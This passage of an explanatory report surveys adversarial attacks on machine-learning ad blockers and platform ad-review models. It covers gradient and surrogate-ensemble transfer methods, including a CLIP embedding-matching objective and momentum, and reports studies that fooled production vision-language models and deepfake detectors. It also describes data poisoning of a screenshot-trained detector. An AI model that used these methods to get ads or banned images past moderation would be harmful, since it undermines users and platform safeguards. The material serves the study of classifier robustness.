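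These results support Tramèr and colleagues' view that hiding a model's weights gives it limited protection if attackers can run it as often as they like, and that replacing images with page structure doesn't remove the problem. However, Shin and colleagues assume that the publisher and the ad or tracking company work together, so their attacker can change more than either party could alone. The figures may be lower when each acts separately.

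The countermeasure changes how the training data is prepared, to correct an imbalance in the yes-or-no features that the attack exploits. It more than halved the attack's success rate on AdGraph, to 40%, without a large loss of accuracy. An ad network would still benefit from that rate because it earns money from each ad that gets through, and a user who still sees 40% of the ads would probably consider the ad blocker broken.

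The claim that visual ad blockers are at a disadvantage has held up well for classifiers that run on the user's computer. It is less certain that the disadvantage is permanent, and Tramèr and colleagues allow that machine learning might one day match human perception. A universal perturbation also has a weakness, because the same mask or footer appears on every page and volunteers who notice it can write a filter rule to remove it. The publisher would then have to disguise it in the page's code, restarting the contest that visual blocking was supposed to end.

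### What became of visual ad blocking

Adblock Plus's parent company, eyeo, tried YOLO and SIFT on screenshots of pages but soon abandoned the approach, according to its *Project Moonshot*. It doesn't mention Sentinel by name, but the method is the same. The first reason it gives is that such a system was easy to evade, and it notes that researchers were already working on adversarial attacks against it. The models were also too computationally demanding to run in a browser in real time, the same picture could be an ad on one page and ordinary content on another, and the data had become hard to manage.

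Sentinel accepted screenshots from anyone, so an ad network could also have submitted misleading ones to teach the detector a hidden weakness. Volunteers can read a proposed filter rule and reject a bad one, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that nobody can check a neural network's weights in the same way.

Engineers at eyeo turned to the page's HTML, the code that describes its structure. In *Shoot for the moon*, Minhas and Hirehal report labelling the elements of 250,000 pages automatically with a modified Adblock Plus. By 2023, eyeo had found that networks that used the HTML's structure outperformed computer vision. It also wanted each prediction within milliseconds. The company calls the HTML approach more robust, but it hasn't published a test like YOPO's. The four blockers that YOPO defeated also relied largely on page structure.

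The company has also looked at using AI to write filter rules instead of classifying pages in the browser. A student in a six-week competition in 2023 adapted a small version of GPT-3 to generate them, according to AdExchanger's *How Eyeo Worked With Students To Innovate On AI*. This approach avoids much of the real-time constraint, because people can check a rule before anyone's browser uses it.

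Percival, the blocker that classifies single images, came closer to practical use but didn't catch on either. Din and colleagues reported that it slowed page display by 4.55% in Chromium and 19.07% in Brave. When a user of Brave's forum asked the company to build it in, the reply was "This would break far too much" (*{Feature Request} Integrate percival adblock into brave*). That brief reply isn't a full account of Brave's reasons, but false alarms are a serious problem for a browser because users may blame it for missing pictures.

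Topciu (2025) reviewed the machine-learning blockers in *Beyond Filter Lists* and concluded that none had become widely used by late 2025. Topciu, who leads a team at the ad-blocking company AdGuard, gives three reasons: filter lists already work very well, good training data is expensive while volunteers maintain the lists for free, and specialised models are open to adversarial attacks. Evasion was therefore only part of the problem, since even a perfectly robust visual blocker would have had to beat filter lists, which were free and mature.

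Vision-language models make this kind of ad blocker easier to build because a developer no longer has to train a detector. Topciu built a prototype in about an hour that takes a screenshot of each post in a social media feed and asks such a model whether to hide it. The model was highly accurate, even when it ran on the user's computer, but it took 10 to 15 seconds per answer. Chrome also limits how many screenshots an extension can take per second, and its standard screenshot function captures only the visible part of the page. In the early tests, the model had to find posts about politics, so the results are better evidence that it can classify posts than that it can recognise ads.

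*XBIDetective* (2025) comes closer to testing that. In a small study, a vision-language model was 86% accurate at detecting whether screenshots of websites contained any ads. A version that reasoned at length before answering often reported ads that weren't there. The study didn't require the models to mark an ad's exact position, which a blocker needs in order to remove it.

Topciu's prototype uses a filter rule to pick out the elements to check instead of searching the whole page, because a page has thousands of elements and sending them all to a model would be slow and expensive. This should also keep one user's picture from affecting the verdict on another user's post, as long as the rule separates the posts correctly.

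If the model runs on a company's servers, an ad network can't download its weights and would have to rely on attacks developed on other models. In Han and colleagues' tests with watermarks, such attacks transferred poorly between families of vision-language models. Running the model remotely would therefore remove part of the attacker's advantage, but users would have to send the company screenshots of what they read. A local model would keep those screenshots private, but the ad network could again use the model's weights to compute gradients.

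AdGuard's view hadn't changed much by 2026. In *Google’s Gemini blocked billions of bad ads*, the company expects AI to help where filter rules struggle, but not to replace them soon, because of AI's cost and speed.

Meanwhile, browser makers have been adopting filter lists. In March 2026, Waterfox switched to the list-based engine developed for Brave. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Perplexity's Comet uses the same engine and that Mozilla has added it to Firefox 149 as a hidden test. On September 1, Mozilla announced an EasyList-based ad blocker for Firefox on iPhones. According to Digital Matters' *The Firefox iOS Ad Blocker Is Off by Default* (2026), it is off by default and doesn't block ads that a website serves from its own address. Those ads include Facebook's sponsored posts, which Sentinel was built to find.

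## Hidden classifiers that screen advertising images for platforms

Anyone who installs an ad blocker gets a copy of its classifier and can compute gradients on it. Platforms such as Google and Facebook also classify advertising images, but they run their models on their own servers and check ads before showing them. An advertiser who submits an image learns little beyond whether the platform accepted it.

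### How platforms review ads

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviews ads mainly with automated tools and has people review them "in some instances", according to its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. The review usually takes less than 24 hours and may cover an ad's images, video, text, targeting and the page it links to. Meta can review an ad again once it is running. It doesn't disclose in that document which models examine the images.

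*Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, published by Google in April 2026, describes screening ads with tools based on Gemini, Google's multimodal model, while people handle complex cases. Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025, and caught over 99% of violating ads before they ran. Up to about 83 million therefore ran before Google caught them, and neither figure can include violations that Google never found. The tools use the age of the account and patterns across a campaign as well as the image.

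*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that compares ad images with written descriptions. One encoder turns images into embeddings and another turns sentences into embeddings in the same space, so that a picture and its description end up close together. Policy experts, helped by a language model, write descriptions of what a policy forbids and of similar things it allows. The system rejects an image that matches clearly more descriptions of forbidden content and approves one that matches clearly more descriptions of allowed content. It sends unclear cases to a fine-tuned language model, and then to a human expert if the result is still unclear. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sending every image to the language model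 would have taken too much computing power.

In a test on tobacco ads, this system found 63.4% of the violations that it or an older classifier found, and the older classifier found 48.2%. The two figures add up to 111.6%, so the models overlapped on only about 12% of the violations. An attacker who fools one model may therefore still fail if a platform runs several.

Other companies adapt public vision-language models. *BLM-Guard*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a model for video ads from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. They started from the public Qwen2.5-VL and trained it partly on ads that professional moderators had labelled. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a multimodal model already used to catch distorted text, inconsistent branding and poor frames before ads go out. *Xuanwu* (2026) presents an industrial moderation model whose tests include recognising promotional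 images and reading obscured text.

### Computing the change on other models

Without the hidden model's gradient, an attacker can compute a perturbation on surrogate models and hope that it transfers. Surrogates rarely have the same list of labels as the hidden model, which may not have a fixed list at all, so attackers often match embeddings instead. They choose a target picture and alter the source picture until the surrogates give both nearly the same embedding:

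maximise over x the sum, over surrogates f, of cos( f(x), f(target) ), with ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is cosine similarity. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a public encoder trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP embeds text and pictures in the same space, so the target can also be a phrase.

Using several surrogates favours changes that work on all of them. Suppose one change raises the similarity by 0.3 on one encoder and lowers it by 0.1 on two others, while another raises it by 0.1 on all three. The first raises the total similarity by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, so the optimiser selects the second, which is more likely to work on an unknown model.

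Wang and colleagues sort the methods for improving transfer into six families, and this attack draws on three. It compares features instead of labels, uses several surrogates, and usually transforms the picture at random during the search. Another family changes how the attacker uses the gradient. Momentum, for example, adds a share of the earlier gradients to each new one, so a quirk at one step has less influence. In their benchmark, momentum raised the ten-step attack's success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16, and from 7.5% to 14.5% on a vision transformer.

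### Public figures under the wrong names

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that embedding matching works on production vision-language models. They took photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift, and altered each one nine times to match each of the other people. They used an ensemble of public CLIP models, 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Then they asked four models to identify the person in each of the 90 pictures:

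| Model | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

They left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures. The last column counts every answer without the right name, including answers that name nobody, so it is a much easier test than the middle one. The 90 pictures come from only ten photographs, so one photograph that is unusually easy to alter would affect nine results.

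With perturbations of up to 4/255, the models almost never named the chosen person, and they did so much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. Perturbations of at most 2/255 were enough to hide ads from Percival, whose gradients the attackers could compute. The tasks differ, but an attacker without the hidden model's gradient probably has to make larger changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their perturbations are visible, especially in high-resolution pictures.

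The attack was also less effective on images containing text. It failed on every model when the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, apparently because the models could read the article. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again if the question directed the model to the text. For pictures of medicine boxes, the attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. Ads often contain a brand name, a price or a slogan, so this weakness could matter more for ads than for portraits.

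It may also help explain why Han and colleagues' watermarks, which they computed on pages of text, transferred poorly between families of vision-language models.

The study's closest cases to advertising involve product pictures. Every model tested recommended a $440 Casio over a $50 watch, but after Zhang and colleagues altered the $50 watch's picture to match a Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch. In another case, they altered an Apple watch's picture by only 4/255 to match a toy made of candy, and most models then chose a Samsung watch over it. Each case used a single pair of products, so neither gives a general success rate. The models also acted as shopping assistants, which is a different task from checking an ad against a policy.

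Zhang and colleagues suggest that the perturbations transfer because they contain features of the target, which any model with similar representations will recognise. When they started from random noise and matched it to the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. This is only one example, and the image did not have to stay close to an original, so a faint perturbation may work differently. Still, the explanation resembles the shared-features hypothesis that Olivier and colleagues proposed for speech recognisers.

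### Sixty deepfake detectors

An attacker who can't inspect a model also has to guess which surrogates resemble it. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (September 2026) measured which kinds of resemblance matter. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated, with one detector for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three backbones were convolutional and three were transformers. Each was pretrained either on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, or on face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

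For each of the 60 detectors, they then used two attacks to alter 2,000 manipulated pictures so that the detector would classify them as real. This produced 240,000 pictures (2,000 × 60 × 2), all with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which they tested on every detector. One attack was AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several methods. The other, CW-EOT, minimises a margin loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both attacks fooled the detector they were computed on over 99% of the time.

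Comparing simple averages could mislead, because two detectors with the same backbone may also share their pretraining. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that differed in one respect at a time. To test the backbone, for instance, they kept the pretraining and training data of both detectors fixed, and compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate:

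| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Type of backbone (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects were statistically significant. The tests on object detectors had already suggested that the backbone matters, but detectors with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining may explain part of that effect. The new results also show that whether the backbone or the training data matters more depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes, while detectors with the same data learn similar features, and that each attack exploits a different similarity. They didn't measure the gradients or the features, so this remains a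 hypothesis.

Attacks using a single surrogate usually failed. Averaged over all the others, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. But an attacker with many surrogates needs only one altered version of a picture to succeed. When Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training pictures, at least one version succeeded 64.48% of the time on average.

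That figure is an upper bound for this set of surrogates, because it assumes the attacker can find out which version works. Under these rules each target had 30 or 40 eligible surrogates, so two attacks produced 60 or 80 versions of each picture. Even if each of 60 versions had only an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

### From deepfake detectors to ad review

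No one has published a test of whether perturbations made on a surrogate model can fool the ad-review system of Google, Meta or any other platform, so we can't use the success rates above to estimate how often an ad altered this way would get through.

The effect of pretraining is the result most likely to carry over to the platforms' classifiers. It appeared with both attacks, although each detector had received further training for its own task. When a company adapts a public model, as Kuaishou did with Qwen2.5-VL, outsiders can use that model as a surrogate with the same pretraining. There may be no public model that shares its pretraining with Google's encoders, and Meta hasn't disclosed enough to tell.

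The detectors are a poor model of ad review. They were small and made a single yes-or-no decision about faces. A platform may combine several models with the ad's text, its landing page and the advertiser's history, and perturbing the image doesn't change that other information. The detectors were also often inaccurate. On a mixture of manipulations, their average AUC was only 75.3%, where guessing scores 50%. Mamede and colleagues trained each version once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

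Trying 60 versions is also riskier on a platform than on a local copy of an ad blocker, because the advertiser has to submit each one. Meta may restrict an account after a violation, and Google suspended 24.9 million accounts in 2025. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts or test them on a related public model first, but the platform could still review each accepted ad later.

### Evaders who don't need gradients

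A more basic objection is that people seldom need such methods to get forbidden images past a filter. An ad network attacking an ad blocker wants its ad to look normal, but someone promoting an illegal service may only need viewers to understand the picture, even if it looks altered.

The best measurement comes from *Stealthy Porn* (2019), for which Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected about 4.04 million images from two Chinese social networks, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, between March and August 2018. They found 4,353 sexual images that had been altered to avoid detection and that advertised something, usually through a contact name or a QR code. The images came from posts and comments, not paid ads, so they had not gone through ad review.

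The alterations were easy to see. Nearly half of the images contained added noise, and about a third had something covering part of the picture. Yuan and colleagues counted an image only if at least one of four widely used detectors missed it, and 35.6% of the images escaped all four. The largest campaign used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of the same picture. Its operators seem to have relied on quantity and variety rather than on finding the best possible change.

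Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with almost invisible changes that escaped all four detectors, and found none. To test their search tool, they made 200 such images with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the gradients of one of the four detectors, and the tool caught 196. This is good evidence that gradient attacks were rare in that setting, but it covers only one kind of promotion on two sites in 2018. Public surrogates have improved since then, and an advertiser selling an ordinary-looking product would have more reason to keep the changes invisible.

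Google researchers Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, built a test from 22 visible alterations similar to ones they had seen people use against Google's image-policy classifiers. None of the alterations requires access to the classifier. Training on faint adversarial perturbations didn't make models more robust to these cruder alterations, so a platform that trained its models to resist gradient attacks could still be vulnerable to them. Larger models and more pretraining data improved robustness. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, found that all three commercial moderation services they tested could still be evaded.

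An advertiser may not need to alter an image to get an ad past screening. Meta's *Circumventing Systems* policy bans attempts to disguise an ad's content, which would cover an adversarial perturbation, but the example it names is cloaking, which hides an ad's real destination page from reviewers. In *Broken Promises*, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project reports that Meta approved test ads that openly broke its rules. One promoted pill parties for teenagers and used a picture made by Meta's own AI tool.
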